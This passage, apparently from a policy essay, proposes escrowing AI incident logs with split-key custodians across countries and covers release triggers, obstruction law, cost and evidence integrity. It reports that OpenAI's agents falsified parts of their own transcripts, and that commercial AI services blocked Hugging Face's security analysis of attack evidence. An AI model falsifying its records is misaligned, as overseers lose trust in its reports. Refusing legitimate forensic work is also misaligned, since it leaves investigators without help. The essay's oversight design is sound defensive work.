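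One event may still silence custodians in different countries, for instance if allied governments cooperate after an apparent AI attack. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses a model from reliability engineering to study AI auditors that share a flaw, and the same mathematics applies to custodians. If there is a 5% chance that one event silences every custodian, the chance of suppression cannot fall below 5%, however many custodians the company adds. For a company with five custodians in allied countries, replacing one with a custodian whose government has different interests may therefore protect the records better than adding a sixth in another allied country.

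### Existing archives and proposals

*POTSHARDS* (Storer, Greenan and colleagues, 2007) describes a prototype built on these principles, which splits the data itself, without encryption, among independently managed archives. The prototype read and wrote 2.5 to 5 megabytes a second and lost no data when a whole archive failed. At 5 megabytes a second, a terabyte would take more than two days, although the system could process many files in parallel. The designers assumed that the archives were unlikely to all turn malicious together. That assumption is less safe when a government can compel several of them.

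Splitting the data itself takes a lot of storage because each share is as large as the original. *Secure Archival is Hard... Really Hard* (Smith, Tabassum and colleagues, 2024) explains that perfect secrecy requires shares this large. Encrypting the file and splitting only the key takes much less storage. The company could reduce storage further by giving each custodian a fragment half the size of the encrypted file, with any two fragments enough to rebuild it. The total would be 2.5 times the size of the log instead of five times. This would not weaken protection in a 2-of-5 scheme, which already needs two custodians. Cleversafe, a storage system that IBM later acquired, also dispersed encrypted data in fragments.

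Someone who copies an encrypted file can wait for a way to break the encryption. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make this a serious concern. Encrypting the archive again would not protect copies already stolen, and it would be slow for a large archive. Smith and colleagues estimate that just reading all of the physics laboratory CERN's 230-petabyte archive would take more than eight months. But most incident logs need secrecy for years rather than generations, so encryption is probably good enough for them.

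Several projects have used threshold schemes to resist government pressure. The Freedom of the Press Foundation developed Sunder, a program that could, for example, let any five of eight news organizations open an activist's files if she was arrested or killed. It never got past an early test version, and the foundation stopped work on it in 2019. Open Privacy's *Shatter Secrets* is a design for travelers who fear that border agents will demand their passwords. It gives shares of the key to people across the border, who must meet in person to recover it. OpenADP's *Open Source Advanced Data Protection for Everyone* responds to Britain's demands on Apple by spreading trust across servers in several countries.

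Recent proposals for AI logs contain many of the parts needed for split custody. *TRUST* (2026), a framework for auditing AI reasoning, encrypts each part of a reasoning transcript separately and publishes only fingerprints. It distributes the keys with a threshold scheme, and each auditor can read only the parts it needs. *EigenAI* (2026) also combines encrypted records, public commitments and threshold-held keys, but it automatically blocks the rebuilding of retired keys. An incident archive would need to keep retired keys recoverable, because people may dispute an event years later.

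*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete design for investigating agents. Monitors outside the agents' control would record every model call, tool call, message, memory change and delegated task. Each organization would continuously publish hashes of its records and disclose the contents only under legal process. Hashes take up little storage, so organizations could keep them for years after the contents are gone. But each organization would still hold its own records, so a government that took over the grid company would control both the logs and the decision to release them. Nobody has yet built the design, and it would need deposits with outside custodians to prevent this.

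### Who decides when to open the records

Custodians cannot settle whether an AI incident has occurred before they open the logs, so the occurrence of an incident is not a workable condition for opening them. Ezell and colleagues quote a definition of an incident from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, that includes harm to people or property and disruption of critical infrastructure. Under that definition, the parties would be disputing whether the company's AI caused any such harm, and the custodians would need the logs to decide.

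There is also no obvious body to decide for them. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. Such a body would be useful in most cases, but one under the president would be a poor judge of an accusation by the president's officials.

Custodians should therefore respond to public events that nobody can dispute, such as a formal government accusation against the company's AI or an emergency takeover of the company. They could then release the evidence in stages:

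- Within a day, they publish the list of jobs that ran during the hours in question.
- Within three days, two custodians open the logs for those hours to a small panel of technical experts chosen in advance.
- The panel reports what it found, and the custodians publish as much of the logs as they safely can.

Redaction would normally break the match with the published hash. The company can avoid this by computing a separate hash of each entry and chaining those hashes. The custodians can then publish an entry's hash in place of its text, and anyone can still check the chain. The company should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise people could work out short entries by hashing guesses. *aiAuthZ* uses a similar method to erase old contents while keeping its log checkable.

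The escrow should also create a public record each time custodians open a file. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a confidential AI service built around a ledger of declarations. The service releases the key to stored conversations only to verified software bound to the same ledger. An escrow could adapt this design so that custodians could use their shares only after entering the opening in a public log. Officials who obtained the shares could still open the file without logging it.

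### What happens if custodians fall silent

Officials might silence the custodians before they can open the records. To guard against this, each custodian could send the others a signed message every day, and several missing messages would count as a condition for release. The difficulty is avoiding false alarms. If each of five custodians misses one day in 100 by accident, at least one will miss a message about every 20 days. At least two will miss the same day about once every three years, and at least three about once every 280 years.

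Three is also the highest number that works for a 2-of-5 scheme, because it leaves two custodians, just enough to open the record. The estimates again assume the custodians are independent, so they should not use the same cloud provider. Officials could also order a custodian to keep sending its messages, the same problem that makes warrant canaries unreliable.

Automatic release creates its own risk, because a criminal or a foreign spy agency could knock three custodians offline to force the others to publish. When custodians go silent, the others should therefore release the logs only to the expert panel, not to the public.

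Once an encrypted archive is public, anyone who gets the password can read it, as happened with WikiLeaks. In late 2010 someone put an encrypted file of US diplomatic cables online, allegedly as insurance in case anything happened to WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, according to Daily Maverick (2011). The *Guardian*, which had received the cables from WikiLeaks, later printed the password in a book, thinking it no longer had any value. A reader used it to decrypt a circulating copy, and all the cables became public unredacted. Schneier, in *Unredacted U.S. Diplomatic WikiLeaks Cables Published*, was not sure how that copy had reached the public or whether it was the insurance file.

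Blaze explains in *Wikileaking a Cryptography Lesson* that changing a login password makes the old one useless, but an old decryption key still opens every copy encrypted with it. Publishing the grid company's encrypted logs would make them almost impossible to destroy, but a mistake with a key could never be undone. Keeping the files with the custodians and using a new key every hour would limit the damage.

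### Why the deposits have to come first

A company that sends its logs to custodians every hour, under a written policy and before any demand, is keeping ordinary business records. Moving or destroying them after trouble starts can be a crime. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1519, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or conceals a record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison.

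The law also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" an investigation, so it can apply before one has started. Congress passed it in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron. The law firm Proskauer explains that courts had read an older obstruction law as requiring a close link to a pending court case.

The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005. It observed that companies commonly have retention policies meant partly to keep information from others, "including the Government" (quoted in Gilbane's *Today's Supreme Court ruling reversing the decision against Arthur Andersen*, 2005). Managers may normally tell employees to follow a valid policy. But Mondaq notes that the decision was narrow and concerned the wording of jury instructions under a different law. It does not protect a company that suddenly starts enforcing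 its deletion schedule when it expects an investigation.

The case of the commodities trader Marc Rich shows the risk of moving records abroad after a grand jury has demanded them. His Swiss company had resisted such a demand despite a contempt fine of $50,000 a day. In August 1983, Time reported, Rich promised to deliver the documents, and three days later customs officers stopped a Swissair jet that was about to leave New York for Zurich with two trunks of his documents aboard. Swiss officials separately seized papers at his headquarters to keep them from the Americans. A host government can take a foreign custodian's records for its own reasons, which is another argument for keeping records in several countries.

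Sending copies abroad is less suspicious than sending originals, because investigators lose nothing. Even so, a prosecutor might argue that an unusual shipment on the morning after the blackout was meant to influence the investigation, and a court order might forbid it. The grid company should leave its originals in place, stop all deletion and ask a lawyer before changing anything. Its routine deposits would already cover the night of the blackout. If no order prohibited further deposits, continuing them on the usual schedule would be easier to defend than sending a special one.

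*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act requires companies to keep the logs they control from high-risk systems for at least six months. After a serious incident, a provider also may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. An escrow would preserve the logs during that time but not the system itself.

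### Cost and dangerous content

Storage would probably be affordable for a large AI company. If the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned averaged one megabyte each, which is a guess, they would take up 481 terabytes. If five custodians each held a fragment half the size of every record, they would need about 1,200 terabytes in total, or $24,000 a month at an assumed monthly price of $20 per terabyte. Images and video would cost more to store, and staff and lawyers at five organizations would add to the expense. Recording everything reliably may be harder than storing it. Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether their monitors would be affordable at the volume of a real service.

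A more serious objection is that two careless custodians would be enough to leak dangerous contents, such as a working attack or stolen passwords from a hacking test. Removing names does not make customers' logs safe either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organizations had pseudonymized or aggregated.

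The company could put the most dangerous passages in a separate file that takes three custodians to open. This would make those passages easier to suppress, but the rest of the log might be enough to answer an accusation. The company should also let old logs expire. In a 2-of-5 scheme, at least four custodians must delete their shares to make a log unreadable, so they would need to coordinate deletions and suspend them during any dispute.

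Reviewers would also need suitable tools. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* reports that when Hugging Face's security team tried to analyze evidence of the July attack with leading commercial AI models, the services blocked the analysis. A panel that expected to read thousands of transcripts in three days should have its own models ready.

### Records that were false before deposit

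Giving copies of a log to five custodians does not ensure that the log was accurate when it was copied. OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some transcripts before anyone copied them, and a dishonest company could do the same. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an agent's ordinary log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes for itself, and proposes backing the log with chip attestations.

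Another approach is to collect evidence from the services an agent contacts. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for what it observed and publish an encrypted copy. Neither the agent nor the company running it could change the receipt. Receipts would help confirm what an agent did at participating services, but they could not prove that it did nothing elsewhere, and an attacker would be unlikely to choose a target that issued them.

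Omissions need a different check. Sardianos and colleagues propose numbering the entries from each monitor so that a missing entry leaves a gap, but the numbering cannot reveal events that the monitor never detected. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include a statement of what it covers. They cite a web archive that had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read those pages only partially. Most of those files had stopped at exactly the maximum size the program could read. A valid signature on such a file proves only that nobody changed the part the program saved.

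The grid company should deposit a similar statement every hour, listing any interruptions and anything it left out. The custodians could then check whether the company had disclosed a gap before anyone accused it.
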